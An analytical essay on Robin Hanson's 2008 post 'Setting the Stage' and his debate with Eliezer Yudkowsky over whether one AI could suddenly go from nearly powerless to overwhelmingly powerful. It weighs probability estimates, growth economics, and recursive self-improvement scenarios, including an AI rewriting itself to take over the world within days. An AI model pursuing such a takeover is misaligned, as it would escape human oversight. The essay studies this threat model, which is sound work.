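# Robin Hanson's "Setting the Stage" and the 2008 debate over sudden AI takeoff

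## What the post says and what its numbers mean

The economist Robin Hanson published *Setting The Stage*, a short post, on 18 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson listed what the two agreed on about machine intelligence, then put numbers on their largest disagreement, which was whether a single AI might suddenly go from almost no power to overwhelming power. He put the chance at under 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he put it at over 70%.

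How people should prepare for advanced AI depends on how its capability grows. If capability grows across many firms and countries at once, people have time to notice trouble, and rivals can check one another. If it grows inside one machine over a few days, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals the machine's makers gave it.

Before becoming an economist, Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to *Robin D. Hanson*, a biographical page from his employer, George Mason University. The page also lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science. Yudkowsky was 29 at the time and worked at the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong as an offshoot of the blog he shared with Hanson.

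Hanson used "hand-coded" AI to mean AI that people program directly. The rival route was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular scanned human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. "FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's capability, over hours or weeks, that leaves it far ahead of everything else. He expected it to come mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. A "hard takeoff" is a change from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too fast for others to respond.

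### Where the post falls in the debate

The argument was already five months old when "Setting the Stage" appeared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), an e-book from MIRI, reprints the exchange, including two posts from 23 June 2008. In one, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would break with every earlier pattern of growth. In the other, Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was trusting a new and untested theory over social science that others had checked for decades. Both were about to travel, and they let the matter drop.

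Hanson resumed the debate in November with four posts, on the 12th, 13th, 15th and 16th, about an imaginary company called UberTool that hopes to improve its own tools until it can take over the world. On the 18th Yudkowsky published "The Weak Inside View", about when past trends are a poor guide to new events. Hanson commented that it was about time for Yudkowsky to reveal the analysis behind his expectations. "Setting the Stage" ends with the same demand. The e-book dates it to the same day and prints it next, which makes it the sixth post of the November exchange. It was the first to set out both positions together.

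The demand got no answer at first, so Hanson wrote "AI Go Foom", quoting it and then setting out Yudkowsky's argument for him as best he could. The e-book dates that post to 10 November, which must be a mistake, since the post quotes a sentence from 18 November. *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, a LessWrong notice from a later re-reading of the debate, gives 19 November.

The e-book text of "Setting the Stage" differs slightly from the original post. Its foreword mentions minor updates and corrections, one of which changes "our differing views on singularity" in Hanson's first sentence to "our differing views on intelligence explosion". The e-book makes the same substitution in the title of Yudkowsky's June post, which the index at LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists as "Optimization and the Singularity". Hanson used "singularity" for any abrupt rise in the rate of growth,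 including the arrival of farming and of industry, while "intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's name for a smart mind making itself smarter. The edit therefore has Hanson describing the dispute in terms closer to Yudkowsky's. The e-book also makes a smaller error in the list of agreements, where an added "on" turns brain emulation from a second route to machine intelligence into one of the foundations of hand-coding.

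### What the two agreed on

Hanson drew up the list of seven agreements alone, and put "seem to" in front of it. Yudkowsky's replies left it standing.

Hanson wrote that both men thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, enough to deserve attention in 2008. Both thought it more likely than not to appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. They accepted two feasible routes, emulation and hand-coding built on a few big insights and many little ones. This description of hand-coding leaves open how much depends on the little insights. In "Friendly Teams", three days earlier, Hanson had argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If that holds for AI, a small team has little hope of getting far ahead of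 the rest of the world through one discovery.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on how to think about the subject. Many people said silly things about it, which were best ignored because the opposite of a silly claim may be just as silly. Mathematics and deep insights, especially probability, could help more than fitting trends or drawing crude analogies. Long-run historical trends were suggestive of the future, but not strongly so. This last point was a larger concession than a reader might expect from Hanson, who relied on such trends. Yudkowsky had asked how surprised he would be if his series of past growth speedups failed to continue, and in a comment under "The Weak Inside View" Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half.

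Last, they agreed that some people should be thinking about how to create "friendly" machine intelligences. Two days before, Hanson had used the word as though an innovation were unfriendly if it let a single competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected, in a comment they both reprinted, that friendliness depended on an AI's final goals and behaviour. He said a mind far stronger than all others could be perfectly friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

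### The disagreements and Hanson's reasons

The modest disagreement was about which route would succeed first. Hanson bet on emulation and Yudkowsky on hand-coding. Hanson took at face value the slow progress of hand-coding and the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that success was many decades away. Reasonable projections of existing trends put emulation about two to six decades from 2008, or roughly 2028 to 2068, so he thought it would probably arrive first.

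The large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it at under 1%. He said he relied most on abstractions from economists who study growth, which group events by some features and ignore others. He wrote that these abstractions had helped to explain innovation in both biology and economies, and that together they made a single suddenly super-powerful AI "pretty unlikely". He promised to say more soon. The figure summarizes his judgment, and the post doesn't include a derivation that would let readers check it.

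Hanson then argued that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why hand-coded AI would come soon, and in the form of one suddenly super-powerful machine. His reason was that he himself applied standard methods to unusual topics, while he thought Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had devised himself, which few other analysts had adopted and which had no record of success across many kinds of event.

The demand is partly fair, because a forecaster who sets aside tested methods for private ones owes an explanation. But this rule only settles who should explain first, and it favours Hanson only if the standard methods fit the case, which was the point in dispute. The demand also combines a claim about when hand-coded AI will arrive with a claim about how fast it will then improve, and either could be true without the other. Such an AI could arrive late and still take off in a week, for example. One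 commenter made much the same complaint, saying that the question was whether the change would be sudden or gradual and that the timeframe was irrelevant.

Yudkowsky first responded that the idea of an intelligence explosion was Good's and that numerous AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson replied that earlier accounts had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail that economists usually work out when they argue about growth. He asked which presentation Yudkowsky thought best, so that he could criticise it.

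### One per cent, ten per cent, seventy per cent

Several readers doubted that the numbers were worth debating. One thought the order of magnitude made no difference, because both 1% and 0.1% were unacceptable risks for such a dangerous event. He suggested it would be safer to say that the risk was appreciable and deserved money and working hours. This is a sound argument for having somebody study the problem, and Hanson had conceded as much in his list. But a factor of ten matters when deciding how many people should work on sudden takeoff and how many on slower dangers, and the argument does not help with that decision.

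A second reader asked if the dispute was really over whether a hard takeoff in the next hundred years had a probability of 0.1 or 0.01. Nine percentage points did not seem a stark difference to this reader, who said the exchange would make a poor case study in how two smart people resolve a disagreement unless Yudkowsky thought the event much more probable than 10%, "say, 70%". Yudkowsky replied, "Next century? Sure, >70%." Hanson compared this with his own figure and called the disagreement substantial, and the reader agreed.

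Percentage points hide the size of these gaps near zero, and odds show it better. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 10% is 1 to 9, and 70% is 7 to 3. Dividing one by another gives

(1/9) ÷ (1/99) = 11  and  (7/3) ÷ (1/99) = 231.

By Bayes' rule, these ratios measure how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from one view to the other. To get from 1% to 10%, Hanson would have needed evidence 11 times as likely if a sudden takeoff was coming than if it was not. To reach 70%, the evidence would have had to be 231 times as likely. The first ratio is about three and a half doublings of the odds, and the second is nearly eight. Both ratios are minimums, since Hanson said "less than" and Yudkowsky "more than". Hanson's guess of "over 10%" was correct, but it made the disagreement look much smaller than it was.

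### Whether the figures describe the same event

All this assumes that the two men were giving odds on the same thing. A reader whom Hanson addressed as "Z.M." asked whether the figures were chances of a hard takeoff given that someone builds a hand-coded AI, or chances of a hard takeoff overall. Hanson replied that he "had conditionals in mind". Yet when he answered Yudkowsky, he compared his under 1% with an unconditional chance of something happening by 2108.

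Correcting for the mismatch cannot shrink the gap between the two estimates. If H is the arrival of hand-coded AI by 2108 and F is a sudden takeoff from it by then, P(F) = P(H) × P(F | H). Hanson's figure was for P(F | H), so his P(F) must be lower. It would be below 0.5% if he gave H even odds, though he never stated a probability for H. Yudkowsky's 70% was for P(F), so his P(F | H) must be at least 70%, leaving aside takeoffs that start from emulations. Comparing the conditional figures gives a factor of 231 or more, as before, and comparing the unconditional ones gives more than 460 if Hanson gave H even odds.

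Yudkowsky's 70% was a strong claim. Another reader asked whether it allowed for other disasters that might halt technology first. An unconditional 70% has to cover civilisation staying on course, AI arriving within the century, and the takeoff being hard once it does. If those three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 89%. The phrase "more likely than not" in Hanson's list of agreements therefore understates Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would arrive.

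Hanson's wording is a more serious problem. He described Yudkowsky's 70% as the chance of a "friendliness-needing event", but as Yudkowsky used "friendly", a powerful AI needs to be friendly however slowly it became powerful. In the same thread, Hanson distinguished the sudden jump from an eventual "singleton", a single agent or authority that ends up controlling the world, by whatever route. He thought the singleton much more likely, though he gave no number. A person could consistently give 70% to some friendliness-needing event by 2108 and under 1% to a sudden one.

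Still, the question Yudkowsky had answered was about a hard takeoff, and on 1 December he wrote that he expected a FOOM to take weeks or hours, "rather than years or decades", and to leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* describes the claim he rejected in similar terms, as a cheap and unnoticed AI becoming powerful over, say, a weekend. These descriptions are close enough to treat as the same event. The gap between their estimates was therefore real and very large, though the exact figure of 231 is unreliable.

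Hanson probably added the word "single" to the key sentence after two commenters had copied it. They quoted "a hand-coded version", where the post now has "a single hand-coded version". The e-book includes the word, so any change came before 2013. If he did add it, he was sharpening the point he cared about most. Yudkowsky remarked in December that most critics of FOOM objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local", the idea that one AI would pull far ahead while the rest of the world stood still. The extra word also made Hanson's estimate safer, because narrowing an event cannot raise its probability.

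Both men had defined the event narrowly, which left out many related scenarios. For example, neither gave odds in the thread that a single project would pull ahead over a year or two. That would be far too slow for Hanson's weekend scenario, but perhaps still too fast for rivals or governments to catch up.

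## The economic argument behind Hanson's 1%

Hanson's argument from the economics of growth rests on two claims. The first, about speed, is that the world economy has switched to a much faster rate of growth several times, so it may do so again. The second, about locality, is that the share of the gain going to whoever moves first has shrunk with each switch. Hanson therefore expected the next switch to be a global takeoff, in which the whole economy speeds up together, rather than a local one. His estimate of under 1% depends on the claim about locality, though he had worked out the claim about speed in far more detail.

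### How fast the next growth mode would be

Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, during which the time output takes to double stays about the same. For *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he started with estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had extended back to one million BC. He replaced the oldest estimates with newer population estimates reaching back to two million BC, then fitted curves to the resulting 54 points.

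He pictured a new mode as a small sector inside the old economy. The sector keeps growing at its own faster rate until it makes up most of the economy, at which point total growth speeds up to match. To combine an old sector *x* with a new one *y*, his preferred model uses

C = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*),

where *a* sets how abrupt the change is. At *a* = 1 the formula is plain addition. Higher values make the switch sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, which makes sense if industry and farming helped each other along.

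The table below lists the doubling times from this model alongside the dates Hanson gave in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. The last column shows the previous doubling time divided by the current one. Hanson included brain size as an earlier mode for comparison, though he acknowledged that it isn't obviously a kind of economic output.

| What grew | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
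|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | about 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming economy | about 10,000 years ago | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | about 200 years ago | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next speed-up is about as large as one of these three, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would be divided by 152, 246 or 144. The new doubling time would then be 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and rounding explains the difference.

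By 2008 his forecast was a doubling time of "a week to a month". He repeated it in *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, where he wrote that the economy was doubling about every 15 years and that earlier speed-ups had been between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, which doesn't match his range. The published range makes sense only with a shorter doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks. Hanson had explained the shorter figure in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Economists had observed a doubling time of 15 years, but his fitted curve would reach a doubling time of about six years once the industrial transition was complete. His forecast therefore assumed that industrial growth would still accelerate considerably.

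On any of these figures Hanson expected extremely fast growth. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. (On Overcoming Bias he called the article's printed opening a bit too bold. It had him "expect" such a break with the past, where his draft had said that one "may" come.)

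Hanson also did not think this required machines smarter than people. Brain emulations no cleverer than the people they copied would be enough. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap substitutes for human workers would affect nearly everything. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. The cost of computing was already falling faster than the economy was growing, and wider use of computers would speed up their improvement. Because Hanson expected all this, he could not easily dismiss Yudkowsky's scenario just because it was fast.

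### Why the leader's share might shrink

Hanson collected his historical evidence on locality in *History of Transition Inequality*, another Overcoming Bias post from June 2008. In the oldest transitions, human ancestors went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to essentially all later people. The transition to farming was less unequal. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest descended from locals who learned to farm in time to survive. The advantage from industry looked smaller still. Western Europe held about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans. He called this a gain of less than 2.5 times, though half divided by 18% is closer to 2.8.

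A day later he suggested three causes. Each doubling time now contained fewer generations, so a successful lineage had less time to multiply before others caught up. People had also become better at sharing information, so a new method could spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Finally, economies had become interdependent over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

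In November he applied the idea to a case closer to AI. His imaginary company, UberTool, owns tools useful for improving one another. It spends millions running this loop, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that such a company's pitch would deserve suspicion. Hanson's reason was that such loops are common in the history of technology but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then asked why a small team of AI minds doing the same thing should be any more believable.

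The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team went on to invent the mouse, and in 1968 it showed hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to improve them. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that even a glimpse of modern software would not have helped much, because a small team would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that good tools need.

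In his next post, "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. His starting example was firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap widens if past wins help a firm win again, if a resource is worth much more than what it takes to seize and defend it, or if design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Trade also narrows it, since a winner who buys from others passes on part of the gain. Antitrust law and cross-ownership can limit how much one firm wins or how much the losers mind. Hanson attributed the milder inequality of the farming and industrial transitions mainly to leakier information.

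Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He focused mostly on recursivity and the self-improvement implied by Hanson's point about past wins, and he thought they explained why human brains took over the world while Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood "recursivity" and did not see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human tool teams do. Both accounts fit Engelbart's failure equally well, so it does little to settle their disagreement about whether an AI rewriting itself would resemble Engelbart's team or the first human brains.

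Hanson's historical trend also has weak points. He counted descendants, and admitted that Western Europeans had gained more in output than in offspring. A reader objected that the inequality that matters is inequality of power. That seems right for this debate, because by 1900 a few industrial countries ruled much of Africa and Asia, and a count of descendants doesn't show this.

Hanson noted that his point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. At 25 years per generation, the hunting economy took about 9,000 human generations to double, the farming economy 36, and the industrial economy less than one. A program that can copy itself in an hour would push the number of generations per doubling back up, even in an economy that doubles every two weeks. Information might also leak less freely. Another reader pointed out that rivals could study a farm or a factory, but would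 struggle to reverse-engineer an AI whose code never left its owner's server.

Most seriously, faster growth turns the same head start into a larger lead. When output doubles every 15 years, a group six months ahead of its rivals leads by about 2%. If output doubles every two weeks, six months contain 13 doublings, and the group leads by a factor of about 8,000. Hanson avoids this only by supposing that the leader's head start shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, so that rivals catch up in days rather than decades. He introduced this assumption with an "if" and gave no evidence for it. It could hold in an economy of fast emulations that all copy one another, but the locals who learned to farm had a very long time to do it. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* describes early villagers growing cereals at Abu Hureyra while almost everyone else still foraged, and foraging societies lasted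 until quite recently across Australia and large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia.

### How good the growth record is

The series in the table has four modes and three speed-ups, and one of those speed-ups compares brains with economies. The precision of Hanson's forecast of "a week to a month" comes largely from his choice between two models fitted to the same data. The alternative to his preferred model was a simple sum of four exponentials, which had almost the same average error (1.8% against 1.7%). It needed an extra mode after 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. It also made the last two speed-ups much smaller, so its forecasts for the next doubling time ran from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998.

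He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060. With data up to 2000, it moved that date to 2020, but the expected growth has not appeared. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). That is longer than the 15 years Hanson started from, and far longer than 6.3 years.

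Data on the distant past are much worse. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a note on the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, describes all six population datasets it compares as "educated guess-work". David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found specific problems with the two early estimates that Hanson had substituted for DeLong's. The figure of about ten thousand people two million years ago comes from genetic evidence, which shows how many ancestors of living people were breeding, not how many people were alive. The other figure, half a million people about 750,000 BC, comes from a paper, but multiplying that paper's area by its population density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the paper's author, the author readily supposed that he had made a mistake. Using the larger number would imply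 that the population shrank before farming began.

The starting date matters even more. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course in economic history, begins with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. Hanson started with about the same number two million years ago, growing to four million by the start of farming. That is between eight and nine doublings. Each doubling takes about 230,000 years if they are spread over two million years, but only 7,500 if they are spread over 65,000. With DeLong's date, farming would have been about 8 times as fast as foraging instead of 250 times, and foraging about 4,500 times as fast as brain growth. DeLong's number may count only the ancestors of living people, so it isn't necessarily the better one. The older population estimates that Roodman preferred also support Hanson, since they give a doubling time of roughly 200,000 years. But Hanson's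 regular speed-ups of 150 to 250 times clearly depend on choices about prehistory that nobody can check very well.

Some researchers doubt that there were separate growth modes. In exponential growth, the growth rate is a constant *s*. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with output *y* and equals *s* × *y*^*B*, where *B* is above zero. A larger economy then grows faster, which makes it larger still, and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. Hanson had fitted a hyperbola himself and rejected it because its average error was 10% and it went to infinity in 2004. The comparison was not quite fair, since his own curves had eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette argued for faster-than-exponential growth and put the critical date around 2052, give or take ten years.

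Roodman's version adds random shocks, so that each year's shock affects later growth. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated *B* at 0.55 and found a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He read the infinity as a sign that growth might rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the whole system might collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. His model fits poorly in the two periods that matter most here. Growth ran well above its predictions in the nineteenth century and below them after 1960. In the discussion under the researcher Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

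Garfinkel was more sceptical of all the simple curves. He ran a regression on population data up to 1700 and got a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He discounted the result because the data were so bad. He thought Hanson's series was the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but that growth within each era was more likely irregular, held under some rough ceiling until conditions changed. I find Garfinkel's position the easiest to defend on this evidence.

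 It also leaves the speed of any future transition wide open.

### Whether the record supports 1%

These curves describe the world's total output, not who produces it. A total that doubles in two weeks could come from millions of firms or from one machine. Only the claim about locality bears on how likely a sudden takeoff by a single AI is, so that likelihood doesn't change if Roodman is right and Hanson wrong about the shape of the curve.

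The transitions alone are far too few to support a figure as low as 1%. If an event has never happened in *n* trials, a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). No small group took over the world in the transitions to farming and industry, so those two trials give a chance of one in four. A 1% chance would require 98 such trials. The older transitions on Hanson's list weaken his case further, because in those a tiny group did end up with nearly everything.

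Hanson could reach a much lower number by counting inventions and companies, since thousands of teams have improved their own tools and he could not recall one that gained sudden power that way. But that works only if a self-improving AI belongs in the same category as lawnmower firms and Engelbart's laboratory, and Yudkowsky objected that the underlying causes would have changed. Hanson also had a theoretical reason for his choice. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that a system with many parts improves smoothly, because even a very large gain in one part usually does little for the whole. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump only if intelligence has many such parts rather than depending mostly on a few insights, and we can't determine which is true from growth statistics. Hanson later protested, in a comment under *Outside view as conversation-halter*, that his case had always rested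 on much more than a projection from the last three jumps.

Hanson also gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the growth pattern would break. Suppose the same chance applies in a world where someone builds a hand-coded AI. Even if he gave a sudden local takeoff no chance while the pattern held, he could stay under 1% overall only by giving it less than a 4% chance if the pattern broke, assuming a quarter chance of a break, or less than 2%, assuming a half. He therefore had to be more than 96% sure that no single AI would leap ahead even when past growth was no longer a guide. That confidence could only have come from his views about leaks, trade and the many small parts of intelligence.

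## Yudkowsky's reply and later verdicts on the debate

Hanson's confidence depended on treating AI as one more case for the economics of growth, and Yudkowsky began by disputing that assumption. In four posts between 18 and 20 November 2008, they debated how to reason about an event with no close precedent.

### Which past events count

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky sorted problems by what a forecaster knows about them. When every part of a system behaves predictably, engineers can calculate a result nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When a problem has many close precedents and people tend to be too optimistic, it is safer to assume the usual outcome. He thought neither method works when the underlying causes have changed. For those problems he recommended the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions,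 and only where the support strongly favors one side.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price. Human engineers produce that trend, and they think at roughly the same speed. He thought progress ought to speed up if minds running a million times faster did the engineering, though he would not say by how much. He would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down. He admitted that he could not think of a past case in which this kind of reasoning had conflicted with a trend.

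This is a good reason not to extend an old trend, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's side of the main dispute. If every firm had engineers who thought a million times faster, the whole economy would speed up without any one firm taking over.

Yudkowsky's next post, "The First World Takeover", gave the first self-copying molecule as an example of something that did take over. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, stars that burned longer than their neighbours passed nothing on to later stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself. Yudkowsky supposed that its chance of forming was 10^−30 and that it made 10^10 copies, which raises the chance of coming across one to 10^−20. The copying errors mattered more than the number of copies. Some faulty copies were better replicators, and errors in copying them produced further designs close to theirs. Everything alive today descends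 from that handful of atoms. No trend in the behaviour of stars suggested this would happen, and Yudkowsky doubted that he would have predicted it.

Hanson disputed nothing important in this history. It shows that a trend can break, and that something tiny can shape everything after it. But the first replicator had no competitors and, as Yudkowsky noted, nothing to trade improvements with. An AI would start among billions of people and probably many other AIs. Life also took a very long time to spread, so it is a better example of a slow path to a singleton than of a FOOM.

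Hanson replied the same day with "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which used a hammer as its main example. A hammer's length, head mass and recoil matter for calculating how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for judging it as wall decoration. Comparing it to a mask of similar colour is therefore superficial for someone packing a tool kit but sensible for someone decorating a room. Hanson concluded that whether a feature is "deep" or "surface" depends on the purpose, and that the real question is which abstractions suit that purpose. He thought the concepts of growth economics suited the question of AI takeoff, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on systems whose overall capability grows with knowledge.

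In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was taking his categories for granted. People know not to hold a hammer up in a lightning storm because they already understand metal and lightning, he argued, but nobody had comparable experience of self-improving AI. To group it with human brains, farming and industry under the word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He also described two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One can reason from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method can work even for a poison that nobody has drunk.

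The objection is sound, but it also applies to Yudkowsky. He grouped AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and in both cases a single lineage came to dominate. His grouping assumes a local takeoff about as much as Hanson's assumes a global one. Hanson complained in December that he saw no reason to group AI with these two events. Hanson's appeal to tested concepts is also limited, because economists had tested them only on economies of humans, whose brains and thinking speeds barely changed over the period.

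Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied his standard evenly, because both men had made simple models of a world in which computers do the research. In Yudkowsky's model, computing power *y* grows as e^*t* while humans do the research, so its rate of increase is also e^*t*. For researchers who run on the computers themselves, he replaced *t* with *y*:

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

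Here *C* is a constant set by the starting point, and computing power becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. The substitution is rough, because if the researchers' thinking speeds up in proportion to *y*, the equation should be d*y*/d*t* = *y*². Its solution, *y* = 1/(*C* − *t*), still becomes infinite at *C*. Yudkowsky did not expect a literal infinity, but he asked whether Hanson's published model was any better tested than this one. Hanson answered that anyone can get such a curve by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. The equation describes a whole civilisation running on its computers, so it is another argument about speed, not locality.

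### "AI Go Foom" and the threshold

Meanwhile, Hanson wrote out the argument he had asked Yudkowsky for. In his version, a machine can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. The machine therefore improves faster than a human mind, and its growth accelerates as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes a slower one, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage, a single computer could go from below human level to taking over the world in a few days.

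The word "eventually" matters because the faster system wins only if it keeps growing faster for long enough. For a single machine to win, its rivals must also fail to reach the same growth rate.

Yudkowsky replied with a correction that he called rushed. His own argument began with the history of optimisation, meaning any process that finds rare and useful arrangements, including evolution and engineering. He proposed fitting reasonable curves to that history and applying them to an AI that puts much of its output into improving its own search. The resulting curve would be flat below some threshold and FOOM above it. He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at a constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve.

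A simple sum shows where a threshold could come from. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

so a *k* of 0.9 produces ten improvements' worth of progress and then stops. With a *k* of 1.01, the total passes two million after a thousand rounds. This would explain why Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then ran out of steam.

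But *k* can change. If the easy improvements come first, an AI could begin above the threshold and soon drop below it. Yudkowsky thought evolution had met no such slowdown on the way to human intelligence, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet far more powerful. He also thought the visible flaws in human reasoning left plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky described a mechanism that could produce a FOOM, but the main gap in his case is that he had no way to estimate whether real AI research would be above the threshold or how long it would stay there.

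### Where they stood at the end of 2008

By December, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to "architecture" against "content". Architecture is the basic design of a mind, and content is the mass of small pieces of knowledge and skill that it contains. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry can grow quickly while no project gets far ahead. He worked out that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. That was nowhere near enough, because he put the growth needed for a takeover at more than twenty orders of magnitude. (He equated this with sixty doublings, though it takes about 66.)

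Yudkowsky said twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He expected it to take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it developed nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He still believed intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture was mostly deep insights.

On 11 December Yudkowsky also wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would be enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. The two-year figure made his position much easier to defend than the "weeks or hours" he had written ten days before, but it also moved away from the sudden event to which Hanson had given a probability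 of under 1%.

### The Jane Street debate and the e-book

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, this time in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks when he reported the result, and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. In a discussion thread about the event, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter pointed out that twenty fewer people voted the second time, while the margin moved by only six. The moderator took the lower count to mean that more people were undecided.

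The two men's remarks about insights were the more useful part of the debate. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson compared intelligence to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of little things. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it to a car, which has a definite design and does a specific job. Hanson also said that machines would somehow have to acquire what people already have in their heads. In his write-up, he argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

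MIRI's e-book of 2013 added a transcript of this debate, a technical report by Yudkowsky and a long summary by Kaj Sotala. Sotala mostly reported what each man had said, but his few comments of his own include a helpful one on locality. He borrowed Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a program runs on many processors. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on one ability, and that ability becomes *n* times better, the group's overall performance improves by a factor of

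1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*].

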